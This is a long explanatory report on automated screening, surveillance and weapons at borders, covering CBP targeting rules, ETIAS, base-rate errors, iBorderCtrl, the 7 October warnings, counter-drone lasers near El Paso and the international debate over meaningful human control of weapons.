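Before a flight to the United States, the airline sends CBP the passengers' booking records, which can include their route, phone number, means of payment and travelling companions. CBP's Automated Targeting System compares these with watchlists, arrest warrants and records of lost passports. It also applies *targeting rules*, patterns that analysts write from intelligence about earlier cases. A hypothetical rule might flag a traveller who bought a one-way ticket in cash the day before and shares a phone number with a known smuggler. An officer at CBP's National Targeting Center reviews a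 match and may clear it, advise the airline not to board the passenger, or mark her for questioning on arrival.

A rule of this kind can pick out someone no agency has heard of, which a watchlist can't do. But the rules are secret, so a traveller who keeps being taken aside can't find out which fact about her is responsible. It may be something innocent, such as a last-minute booking change because her father was ill.

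Outcomes are rarely public either. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens US air passengers, used similar rules in a programme called Quiet Skies to choose which passengers undercover air marshals would watch on flights. In 2018 its officials told congressional staff that marshals had monitored about 5,000 passengers over several months and found that none needed further scrutiny. DHS ended the programme in June 2025, saying that it had cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped any terrorist attacks. The programme might have deterred people, so this record doesn't prove that the rules were useless.

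Smuggling is much more common than terrorism, and flags for it sometimes lead to seizures. In 2023 a CBP system flagged a car in southern California for an odd pattern in its crossing history, and officers found 75 kilos of drugs in it, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The Future of the Border Is Even More Dystopian Than You Thought* (2024). To judge the system, we would need to know how many other cars it flagged that year.

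Border Patrol also looks for suspicious travel patterns on roads well inside the United States, according to the Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025). Cameras, many hidden in traffic barrels, photograph number plates, and software records each plate number with its location. Over time, these records form what the agency calls a vehicle's "pattern of life". An algorithm flags abnormal routes, such as one that seems to avoid a checkpoint, for a person to inspect. An agent who finds the trip suspicious may ask local police to stop the car, and the officer then looks for a traffic offence to justify the stop.

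In February 2025, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving parcels from families in South Carolina to relatives in Mexico. After a request from Border Patrol, a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped him for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said had come from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money and the truck. His employer estimated the legal fees at $20,000.

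In 2022, Alek Schott of Houston drove to a town near the border for a business meeting and stayed one night. Sheriff's deputies held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. One deputy said afterwards, "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens." Schott's lawyers argue that the remark means most of the department's searches find nothing.

Former officials disagree about how well the flags work. One ex-agent in California told Tau and Burke that 85 percent of his stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no seizure based only on plate patterns. The agent chose his stops himself, so his figure may reflect his judgement more than the algorithm's accuracy. CBP says it uses the readers under strict policies and for defined security purposes, but it would not discuss how they operate.

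Each person involved in a stop like Schott's knows only part of the reason for it. The Border Patrol agent sees the route but never meets the driver, and the deputy who makes the stop may know only that someone finds the car suspicious. If the deputy's report leaves out the tip, a judge can't examine the flag. Senator Markey's office published a letter to CBP in November 2025 that objected to these pretexts, and OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) quoted the letter's warning about "unchecked government power".

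### Europe's travel authorisation

The EU is taking a more open approach with the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). Visitors who don't need a visa, such as Americans and Britons, will have to fill in an online form and pay €20 before travelling to any of 30 European countries. Software will compare the answers with police and migration databases, a watchlist, and *screening rules*, which the EU regulation describes as an algorithm for profiling.

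The screening rules pick out applicants by combinations of age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and type of job. A rule might pick out people in their twenties from a certain city who work in a certain trade. Officials choose the combinations using statistics, including figures on which groups have overstayed or been refused entry. The regulation forbids rules based on age or sex alone and rules that use race or religion, but a city and a nationality together can come close to identifying an ethnic group.

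The system automatically approves an application with no match, usually within minutes. If there is a match, Frontex staff check that it concerns the applicant, and officials in a member country then decide manually, which may take up to 30 days. They cannot refuse someone automatically because she fits a screening rule. Anyone they refuse learns the grounds and can appeal. Applicants have more protection than a driver in Texas, though much depends on whether an official with a queue of cases looks for anything beyond the match.

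None of this is running yet. Officials planned to start ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026, but in August the EU removed that date from the official website (The Connexion, *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*). The Commission had set no new date (Which?, *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). In October, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) put the launch in 2027 at the earliest, because the EU wants its Entry/Exit System to be stable first. Under current plans, travellers without an authorisation will still get in during the first six months after launch.

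### A million travellers and 100 real targets

Suppose a million people cross a border and 100 of them are the kind of traveller the authorities are looking for. A scoring system flags 90 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

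Of the 10,089 people flagged, only 90 are real targets, or about one in 112. The general formula is

*share of flags that are right = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × w)*

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real targets that the system catches, and *w* the share of other people that it wrongly flags. Because *b* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *w*. A system that caught all 100 targets would add only ten correct flags. For half the flags to be right while the system still caught 90 targets, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000.

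The filter may still be worth having. An officer who questions flagged travellers is about 89 times as likely to be facing a target as one who picks at random from all travellers, of whom one in 10,000 is a target. At five minutes each, questioning everyone would take 83,000 hours. Questioning only the flagged travellers would take 841 hours, about 1 percent of that time, and would include 90 percent of the targets.

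This works only if the next step places little burden on the traveller and can distinguish targets from innocent people. If five minutes of questions cleared 99 percent of the innocent people and missed one target in ten, about 100 innocent people and 81 targets would remain, and a thorough search of those 181 would be easy to defend. But the second check has to add new evidence. An analyst who rereads the booking record that triggered the flag will tend to find it suspicious for the same reason. If a flag alone leads to refusal or arrest, officers will refuse or arrest 9,999 innocent people along with the 90 targets.

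### The iBorderCtrl trial

The EU-funded research project iBorderCtrl tried to automate a second check on travellers. It ran from 2016 to 2019 with a grant of about €4.5 million. Before the trip, an animated border guard would question a traveller over her webcam, asking what was in her suitcase and whom she was visiting. Software tracked small movements of her face and head, compared them with patterns learned from people lying or telling the truth, and produced a score for the human guard at the border. Partners in Hungary, Greece and Latvia were to test the system with volunteers.

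The published accuracy comes from an early laboratory test on 32 people, some of them told to lie, in which the software judged about three-quarters of cases correctly. With so few participants, chance alone could shift the result by some 15 percentage points in either direction. The participants were also playing a role and had nothing to lose, whereas a real traveller may be exhausted or afraid of uniformed officers.

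Psychologists objected mainly that no facial movement reliably shows that a person is lying, so a larger sample might only have measured nervousness more precisely. A reporter for The Intercept who tried the system at the Hungarian border in 2019 said she had answered all 16 questions truthfully, but the software marked four of her answers as false. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued to see the project's ethical and legal assessments. In 2021 an EU court granted him partial access but let the research agency withhold much of the rest to protect commercial interests.

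If 100 of a million travellers were targets, a lie detector that was 75 percent accurate for both targets and innocent people would flag 75 targets and 249,975 innocent people. At 85 percent, the accuracy its developers hoped to reach, it would still flag almost 150,000 innocent people. The system was never used to decide a real traveller's case.

### What the next model learns

Officers who act on a model's flags also produce the data that engineers use to train its next version. Suppose that 10,000 cars a month use each of two roads and that 1 percent of the cars on both carry drugs. Acting on an early hunch, police search 900 cars on the western road and 100 on the eastern one. They find drugs in nine cars on the western road and one on the eastern. If engineers train a model on the seizures, it will rate the western road as nine times as dangerous, police will search it even more, and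 the next month's seizures will seem to confirm the rating.

A model that accounts for the number of searches avoids this mistake, because seizures *per search* are the same on both roads. But its data still contain nothing about the kinds of cars that police never stop. To find out about those, an agency has to search some vehicles at random and record the results separately. CBP has done this for many years with travellers and vehicles at official crossings, to estimate how many offenders its officers miss. Random searches are harder to justify on a Texas highway, where police need a legal reason for each stop.

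Records of failure matter as much, because if a stop finds nothing and the report doesn't mention the tip, the people who maintain the algorithm may never learn that the search was empty. Refusals leave even less to learn from. When ETIAS officials turn down an applicant because people like her tend to overstay, nobody can find out whether she would have gone home on time. The overstay figures may also include visitors who left on time but whose exit was never recorded, so errors in one European system could make applicants look suspicious in another.

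Forecasts have a related problem because detections, like arrests near the towers, depend partly on what the guards do. If an agency sends more patrols to a route because of a forecast, the model will count any resulting rise or fall in detections as a change in migration.

### The warnings before 7 October 2023

Attacks by armed groups are much rarer than smuggling runs, and the attackers study the defences. Armies therefore rely less on statistics than on *indicators*, which are actions an enemy would have to take before attacking, such as rehearsing, moving weapons or changing how it communicates. Analysts compare sensor data and intercepted messages with what is normal, then give commanders an assessment that they may accept or reject.

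Israel's border with Gaza had some of the densest surveillance in the world. In 2021 the army completed a 65-kilometre barrier there for about $1.1 billion. It had a fence six metres high, an underground wall with sensors to detect tunnels, cameras, radar and remote-controlled guns. On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies broke through in dozens of places, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

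Israel had signs that Hamas was preparing the attack of 7 October 2023. More than a year earlier, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages, which the Israelis code-named Jericho Wall. It described a barrage of rockets, drones to disable the cameras and automated guns, and fighters crossing the border on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that a day-long Hamas exercise closely followed the plan. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary, according to emails that The New York Times saw. The soldiers who watched the camera feeds, most of them young women, had reported men rehearsing raids and examining the fence. The night before the attack, the security services noticed that dozens of phones in Gaza had switched to Israeli SIM cards.

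Israeli leaders discounted these signs because they believed Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet, work permits and money for Gaza. They also thought the plan was beyond the group's abilities. According to the army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, planners had assumed a ground raid could come through at most eight points, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. Hamas had also trained often and activated SIM cards before without attacking, so each sign had an innocent explanation that had been correct until then.

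Commanders who conferred before dawn saw no need for a general alert. A simple rule shows why that was probably the wrong choice even on their own view of the odds. An alert is worth raising when

*p × H > C*

where *p* is the probability of an attack, *H* the harm that the alert would prevent and *C* its cost. If waking the garrisons and sending up aircraft costs a thousandth of the harm it might prevent, commanders should do it whenever the chance of an attack is above one in 1,000. The difficulty is that at one in 1,000, nearly every alert will be false, and soldiers and leaders stop believing in alerts. Israel called up reserves in the spring of 1973 against an attack that never came, and hesitated that October when one did. Cheap partial measures, such as moving a few units or waking the soldiers nearest the fence, are one way to keep responding without wearing everyone out.

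The attackers then used drones to drop explosives on cameras and guns, and snipers shot at others. The New York Times, citing Israeli officials, reported that drones also bombed the cellular towers that carried the system's signals, so soldiers in the control rooms could no longer see where bulldozers were tearing down the fence. Many distant sensors and weapons thus depended on a few links that were easy to hit. The army had reduced the number of troops at the fence partly because it trusted the technology, and too few soldiers were nearby to take over.

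Better detection would have helped little before the attack, because people had already noticed the drills and had the plan. A predictive model might not have done better than the colonel either. Its training data from the preceding years would have contained many exercises and no invasion, so it would probably have given an invasion a very low score. Software could have helped in a more modest way, by showing one person the plan, the July exercise and the observers' reports together.

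### Software that assembles and drafts

*Data fusion* means joining records from separate sources so that an analyst can search them together. It often uses a graph, in which each person, phone, car or address is a point and each known connection is a line. Two visa applicants who have never met may both be connected to a phone number in a smuggler's contact list. The shared number is a useful lead if it belongs to the smuggler's partner, but not if it belongs to a taxi driver.

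The US uses such graphs at its border. Ray Shuler, a DHS technology official, said at an industry fair that his staff had gone from hundreds of millions of points to "multibillion-node graphs", according to the Pulitzer Center. Officials there said they needed machine learning to make sense of so much data. In graphs that large, nearly everyone has a short chain of connections to somebody suspicious, so the base-rate problem also applies here. Joshua Powell, who directed CBP's work on AI, spoke of learning who abroad is "thinking, planning" to enter and why. Connections between records can show that two people are in contact, but they are weak evidence of intent.

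The documented military tools for border work are Northern Command's copy of Maven and the Army's forecasting model. Published accounts of the border task force's forecasting work do not describe a language model (AI that writes text) drafting assessments of migrants or smugglers for the task force's commander.

Armed forces use language models for this kind of work elsewhere. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI for Thunderforge, a project in which AI agents help staff in Europe and the Pacific draft and test campaign plans. That December it gave its personnel GenAI.mil, a general chatbot service that initially used a Google model. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and runs much of Maven, said in 2025 that it had begun sending out some intelligence reports that no human had written. The Guardian and its partners reported in March 2025 that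 Israel's Unit 8200 was building a language model, trained on intercepted Palestinian conversations, so that officers could ask questions about people under surveillance. It is unclear whether soldiers have used it to decide whom to stop or arrest.

A drafting tool of this kind typically searches a store of reports for passages related to an officer's question and has the model summarise them. It can read thousands of reports in the time an analyst needs for one. It can also invent a detail, leave out an important passage, or treat five reports that repeat one informer's account as five sources. An analyst can catch an invented detail by opening the cited report, but an omission is much harder to notice because the summary gives no sign of it.

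If an Israeli commander had asked such a tool in September 2023 whether Hamas was planning a large attack, most of the reports it found would probably have described a group that wanted calm. A faithful summary would have spent several paragraphs on that view and one sentence on the dissenting analyst from Unit 8200. An officer could instead ask the tool every morning for the strongest case that an attack is imminent, without an analyst having to risk annoying a superior. Israeli military intelligence has kept an office for arguing against the prevailing view since the 1973 war, but in 2023 commanders still believed that Hamas was deterred.

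## Armed systems on borders, from remote-controlled guns to counter-drone weapons

When a border system wrongly flags someone or makes a bad forecast, people usually have time to check it before anyone gets hurt. They have less time on the few borders where sensors guide a weapon. US surveillance towers are unarmed and alert agents instead. But South Korea has tried an automated gun near its border with North Korea, Israel has remote-controlled guns around Gaza, and US troops near the Mexican border have a laser for shooting down drones.

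### A sentry gun in Korea

The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea is a strip about 4 kilometres wide and 240 kilometres long, with fortifications on both sides. Thousands of soldiers guard it, though most nights are uneventful. To help with this work, the South Korean company Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed the SGR-A1, a machine gun on a fixed mount with its own sensors. SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots* puts the 2006 price at about $200,000 each and cites a report that units were in the zone as early as 2010. It is unclear whether any are still in use.

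The SGR-1's heat and motion detectors first detect something moving and alert a command centre, according to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*. The gun also has a low-light camera and software that distinguishes people from animals, according to Kumagai's *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (2007). The system then prompts the intruder to speak an access code and checks the answer with voice recognition. If the intruder has not given a valid code by the time he is ten metres away, the gun can sound an alarm or fire rubber bullets or live rounds, according to *DMZ Tech & Robots* on DMZ War, a fan site and so a weaker source.

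Accounts conflict on who chooses among those responses. Early reports described an automatic mode in which the gun could open fire by itself, but Samsung Techwin denied it. Lawfare, a website on national security law, cites two denials. In 2007 the company said a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically. The article adds that neither the company nor South Korea could admit to an automatic mode if there were one, so the denials don't prove that the gun lacks one.

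An outsider couldn't tell by looking at the gun whether it was autonomous or remote-controlled, because the difference may be a few lines of software. DoDAAM, another South Korean company, built a larger turret called the Super aEgis II. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically. They had added a password that an operator must enter before the turret can shoot, because all their customers were worried that it might make a mistake.

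With either kind of gun, the access code is a fair test of whether someone is a South Korean soldier but a poor test of whether he is an enemy. According to Military Periscope, the SGR-A1 works on the presumption that anyone who enters the zone is an enemy. In July 2025 a North Korean civilian crossed the line that divides the DMZ. South Korean soldiers noticed him before dawn with thermal equipment and watched him lie low all day. After dark they approached, told him who they were and led him out, ending an operation of about 20 hours. He could not have known any code, and he was saved because the soldiers had time, could walk up to him and did not have to treat him as an attacker.

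### The gun towers on the Gaza fence

Israel calls its system *Roeh-Yoreh*, Hebrew for "sees-fires". It entered service in 2008, according to The New Arab. StrategyPage's *Iron Man Is Jewish* (2008) says the army wanted it because Palestinian fighters often attacked the patrols along the fence, killing some soldiers each year and kidnapping one. A gun on an unmanned tower let the army respond without sending anyone into an ambush.

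When sensors pick up movement, an observer in a command centre checks the pictures. If she thinks it is an intruder, she opens the armoured top of a tower and brings out a machine gun. The gun has its own camera, with night vision and zoom, which gives her a better look at the person. She can then shoot "at the push of a button", as Greenberg put it in *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza*.

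The observer has needed permission to fire. In 2007 Defense News reported that the army hoped eventually to link sensors and guns into an automated system, but that a commanding officer would have to approve each shot until the generals trusted the sensors and the young soldiers knew the equipment. The army has said little in public about how approval works now. An officer has experience and can be held accountable, but he probably judges from the same video as the observer, so he may have little new evidence about who the person is.

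That evidence is often thin. Harris (2016) visited a spot on the fence with a permanent camera and machine gun, both run from the observation room, and a soldier there told her that a man in view was a "Hamasnik", a member of Hamas. He may have been right, since militants planted bombs near the fence and had come out of a tunnel there in 2014, but farmers also worked near the fence. The army kept a strip of land on the Gaza side off limits, and in 2010 the UN's humanitarian office reported that Israeli fire had killed and injured civilians in it. In these cases a human decided to shoot, whether from a tower or on the ground, and distance made it harder to decide correctly.

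Remote control affects the operator's judgement. She is in no danger, so she can wait and watch when a soldier on patrol sometimes can't, but she also risks very little by firing. Israel has since put remote-controlled turrets in the occupied West Bank, where they overlook residents rather than a border. People in the Al Arub refugee camp told the Los Angeles Times (2022) that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in tear gas. "We know not to open anything," said a shopkeeper, meaning his doors and windows.

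A remote-controlled gun also fails if it loses its link to the operator, as Hamas showed when it attacked the fence's cameras, guns and signal towers on 7 October 2023. In *Robotic Guns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier had warned that an enemy might also take over the controls, or disguise vehicles so that the sensors detect nothing suspicious and the operator never considers shooting.

### Landmines and the treaty withdrawals

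Schneier compared such guns with minefields, which nobody can hack or jam because nobody controls them. An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or catches a tripwire. Soldiers made the last human decision when they laid it, possibly decades earlier and without knowing who would walk there. It will kill a soldier, a smuggler or a child alike, and it stays armed after the war ends. In June 2024, according to South Korea's military, mines killed and injured North Korean soldiers working on their own side of the DMZ.

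Mines are less discriminating than any armed robot on a border. Even in the automatic mode that its maker denied it had, the SGR-A1 would at least pick out a human and ask for a code. Mines are also much harder to withdraw, because someone could switch off the SGR-A1, but clearing a minefield means finding every mine.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A charge that a soldier sets off by wire after looking at the target falls outside the ban, even if the explosive is identical. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on who triggers the weapon, which is also a central issue in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons.

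More than 160 states joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia never did, and its forces have laid mines across Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the treaty because, they said, the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted their forces to be free to use mines if needed. Finland followed in April. Its government said it saw no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for one on its land border with Russia, which is more than 1,300 kilometres long. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a country notifies the UN. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

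Mines suit these countries because they are cheap, need no operator or radio link, and slow an invading army while defenders get into position. The same qualities make them hard to control. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in the treaty. Opponents of the withdrawals point to civilian casualties. Landmine Monitor, an annual report by campaigners against mines, counted more than 6,000 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 2024, and about nine in ten of those whose status was known were civilians.

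People control a minefield mostly by deciding when to lay it. Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, said in February 2026 that his country would soon be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose. Asylum seekers and smugglers walk through the same forests that an invading army might use, and in peacetime they would be the most likely to step on the mines. Waiting for a threat before laying mines would protect them better, but the government would then have to decide quickly, using whatever warnings it had at the time.

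### Why drones press for an automatic response

A person on foot takes minutes to cross open ground, but an attack drone can cover two kilometres in under a minute, and several can arrive together. To shoot one down with a laser, the system has to classify the drone, work out which way it is facing, choose a weak point and hold the beam there while both are moving. Seapower describes research at the US Naval Postgraduate School on using AI for these steps, which are slow for a human operator, especially against many drones.

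Suppose, with invented numbers, that several drones approach together at 40 metres a second and the crew detects them two kilometres away. They arrive in 50 seconds. The laser needs five seconds to burn through each one.

| How the crew approves shots | Time needed | Drones stopped in 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks each drone for 10 seconds | 15 seconds per drone | 3 |
| A person checks the group once for 10 seconds | 10 seconds, then 5 per drone | 8 |
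| Software checks each drone for 1 second | 6 seconds per drone | 8 |

Approving each shot separately lets most of a large group through. Nearly all the gain from automation in this example comes from dropping the separate approvals, which the crew can do without removing the human. With one approval for the group, an officer still decides whether an attack is happening but no longer checks each target, so if one of the eight is a friendly drone or a light aircraft, the laser will fire at it too.

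Jamming adds to the pressure. If an enemy blocks the link between a weapon and its operator, the weapon can either hold its fire or continue without the operator, and engineers have to choose which in advance, without knowing the circumstances. Defenders often stop drones by jamming the pilot's signal, but this doesn't work on a drone that steers itself or is controlled through a fibre-optic cable, so they need a weapon that physically destroys it.

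The US military has already tested a fully automatic version away from the border. In *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*, Lopez (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth watched a test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2026, where Hegseth said the system "autonomously cued, targeted and eliminated" incoming drones and missiles. Everything flying at the range was presumably part of the test, but a system used over a border town would also encounter police helicopters, hobby drones and party balloons.

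### Drone defences on Europe's eastern border

About 20 Russian drones flew into Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, and Polish and allied fighter jets shot down several of them. Using jets against cheap drones was expensive and also dangerous. A house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof, and a Polish minister later said that everything pointed to a missile from one of Poland's own aircraft.

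The following month, the European Commission proposed a European Drone Defence Initiative, which grew out of proposals for a "drone wall". It would link sensors, jammers and weapons across member countries. The Commission aimed to have a first capability by the end of 2026 and a fully working system a year later. National forces would operate the weapons, so each country's rules would determine who may approve a shot.

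Poland is also building its own system, for about €2 billion. Cezary Tomczyk, a deputy defence minister, told The Guardian in December 2025 that it would include machine guns, cannons, missiles and jammers. Some of the guns would be used only in war or extreme situations, because the rounds they fire into the air fall back to the ground. This is a sensible form of control that doesn't depend on anyone making a decision in seconds. Officials decide in advance which weapons crews may use in peacetime, when a mistaken shot is likely to do more harm than the drone.

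Poland and Romania have also begun deploying Merops, a small American drone that intercepts other drones. According to the Associated Press, it can use AI to navigate when jamming cuts off its satellite and radio signals. Soldiers launch it, but they cannot intervene afterward if the jamming also stops them from calling it back.

Many of the objects crossing this border are unrelated to any attack. In October 2025, balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes from Belarus repeatedly closed Vilnius airport. Lithuania's government called them part of a hybrid attack and said it would shoot them down. A balloon looks much the same on radar whether a smuggler or a hostile state released it. Customs officers would want to follow it to whoever collects the cigarettes, but an air-defence crew would want to shoot it down.

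### Lasers near the Texas border

US troops have faced similar uncertainty with the Army Multipurpose High Energy Laser, which AeroVironment builds. Army Recognition describes a 20-kilowatt version that can search for and track several targets while a single operator runs it with something like a game controller. The software does most of the tracking, and the operator fires. A laser doesn't scatter bullets or fragments over a town. AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, said a shot costs about $3, compared with some $4 million for a Patriot missile. The low cost helps against a swarm of drones, but it also removes one reason to hesitate before firing.

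In the first incident, in February 2026, civilian border officers fired the laser near El Paso. DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* (2026) explains that the military task force was not authorised to shoot down drones in the area, so it trained CBP staff on the weapon instead. A source said Hegseth had approved the transfer. On the night of 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, but lifted it within hours.

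Officials and reporters gave four versions of what the laser had hit. A Trump administration official said cartel drones had breached US airspace. The Jerusalem Post mentioned four suspected cartel drones, while Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the laser had hit nothing. A US official told NPR (2026) that CBP had shot down a suspected drone, but NPR added that it now appeared to have been a party balloon. A balloon is the most likely target, because sources told Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues that CBP had shot down balloons (*Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*), and in August the Pentagon's news service described a later operation as the laser's first success against cartel-linked drones on this border.

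The second incident came two weeks later near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. This time soldiers shot down a small CBP drone. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the agencies involved called it "a seemingly threatening unmanned aerial system operating within military airspace". The location matters because federal law lets the military stop drones that threaten its bases and missions but gives it no general power to police airspace. The statement did not identify who approved the shot.

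CBP had not told the task force that it was launching a drone. The laser tracked and destroyed its target as intended, and a person was in the loop, but he did not know about the launch, which CBP could have reported by phone. The same mistake could become more common if CBP buys drones that take off within minutes of a tower alert, unless every launch also appears on the laser crew's screen.

The agencies disagreed about whether using the laser required approval from outside the chain of command. The Pentagon and CBP told congressional aides that they could use it without the FAA's prior approval, according to The Jerusalem Post. In a letter asking three inspectors general to investigate, Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) pointed out that the law they relied on also requires the military and the FAA to assess the risk to airspace first. The FAA said the military had not supplied the data for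 an assessment before El Paso. Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, countered that there had been 14 months of coordination. The head of the FAA told a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated".

In March the military tried to reassure the FAA with a test at White Sands. Testers fired the laser for up to eight seconds at the body of a grounded Boeing 767, which suffered no structural damage, according to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. They also checked a safety feature that blocks the beam near other aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) recounts how the laser shut down while following a mock target without firing. The cause, unclear at first, was that the system had detected a distant airliner heading for Albuquerque, within about one degree of the laser's line of aim.

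Here the software can stop the human from firing, which reverses the usual arrangement. AeroVironment (2026) says the block works even if an operator accidentally points the laser at protected aircraft. This is a good use of automation, because wrongly blocking a shot at a smuggler's drone does little harm, while hitting an airliner could do a great deal. In the test, the feature reacted to a radio signal that airliners broadcast to report their position. Small drones and balloons generally send no such signal, so the block would probably not have prevented either incident in February. Some military and police aircraft also fly with the signal switched off, and for them the system must rely on other data.

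The FAA (2026) announced in April that the laser posed no increased risk to the flying public, and the military promised to keep coordinating its use. On 25 and 26 August, soldiers used it to bring down the three cartel drones in the Rio Grande Valley. The Jerusalem Post reported that the military did not initially say whether the drones were over US or Mexican territory. Mexico's president has said that unilateral US action on Mexican soil would be a grave breach of sovereignty.

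These drones were judged hostile because of how people were using them. Joint Task Force – Southern Border (2026) said the drones were directly supporting activities that posed a physical threat to US personnel. Taylor, the force's commander, spoke of smuggling and spying and said his troops would "not tolerate hostile surveillance". The release mentioned no weapon on any of the drones, and Taylor said in September that his force had not yet seen a lethal drone there. Shooting down a lookout's drone is far less serious than shooting the lookout. But a drone that only watches leaves time to call CBP and the FAA before firing, so the argument for automatic fire, which depends on having only seconds to act, doesn't apply to it.

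Within two weeks the laser had brought down 11 drones, and officials told CBS News (2026) that the number of drones probing the border in the Rio Grande Valley had fallen by about 75 percent. This was a short trial in one valley. The laser may well have deterred smugglers, but they could also have been waiting or flying somewhere else, just as people walk around the towers.

The table compares the division of work in each system, with the unarmed US tower included for contrast.

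| System | Target | Machine's task | Human's task | Can the human stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance tower | People and vehicles | Detect, classify, track and alert | Decide whether to send anyone | It has no weapon |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | People in the DMZ | Detect a person, demand a code, aim | Turn a key and press the fire button, according to the maker | Yes, unless it has the disputed automatic mode |
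| Gaza fence gun | People near the fence | Detect movement, show the target, aim and fire on command | Judge the picture, get approval, fire | Yes, by not firing |
| Anti-personnel mine | Whoever sets it off | Explode | Choose where and when to lay it | No |
| Merops interceptor | Drones | Steer to the target, even under jamming | Launch it | Possibly not once jamming cuts the link |
| Army laser in Texas | Drones | Track, hold the beam steady, block shots near aircraft | Choose the target and fire | Yes, and the software can also stop the human |

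## What counts as human control over a decision

The soldiers who shot down a border agency's drone near Fort Hancock didn't know whose it was, but by the usual description a human was in control. For more than a decade, governments have argued over how much a person must know and be able to do before a decision counts as under human control. They have mostly argued about weapons, but the same question arises when an officer confirms a face match or a gate refuses a traveller.

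### Three formulas for human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase *meaningful human control* in 2013. Many states now use it, and so does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate said that the law requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

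ICRC (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the targets, area, duration and scale of all others. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is hard to picture a real battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without seriously endangering civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also argues that armed forces should limit attacks on objects to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be back on its usual route when the weapon finds it.

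The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department reissued the directive in January 2023. Officials have deliberately left "appropriate" open. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 paper in which the US government called it "a flexible term" with no fixed level for every case, and Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* gives a stricter reading, in which commanders and operators must remain able to understand a system, intervene in it and override it. In June 2026 a Senate committee endorsed a draft law that would require both appropriate levels of human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate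 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

A newer formula comes from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the report a week later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. Italy's delegate said people may exercise this control directly or indirectly.

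Delegates had disagreed about whether "control" or "judgement" should come first. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control". Israel wanted control first because it thought the old phrase suggested that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that if the text called only the judgement human, someone might argue that a machine could control itself. The delegates adopted Israel's order. Türkiye then said, according to another United Nations transcript, that it understood the wording to set no new legal standard, and Russia still holds that each state should choose its own forms of control. The report is not a treaty, and in November a review conference gave the group two more years instead of a mandate to negotiate one, Jurist reported.

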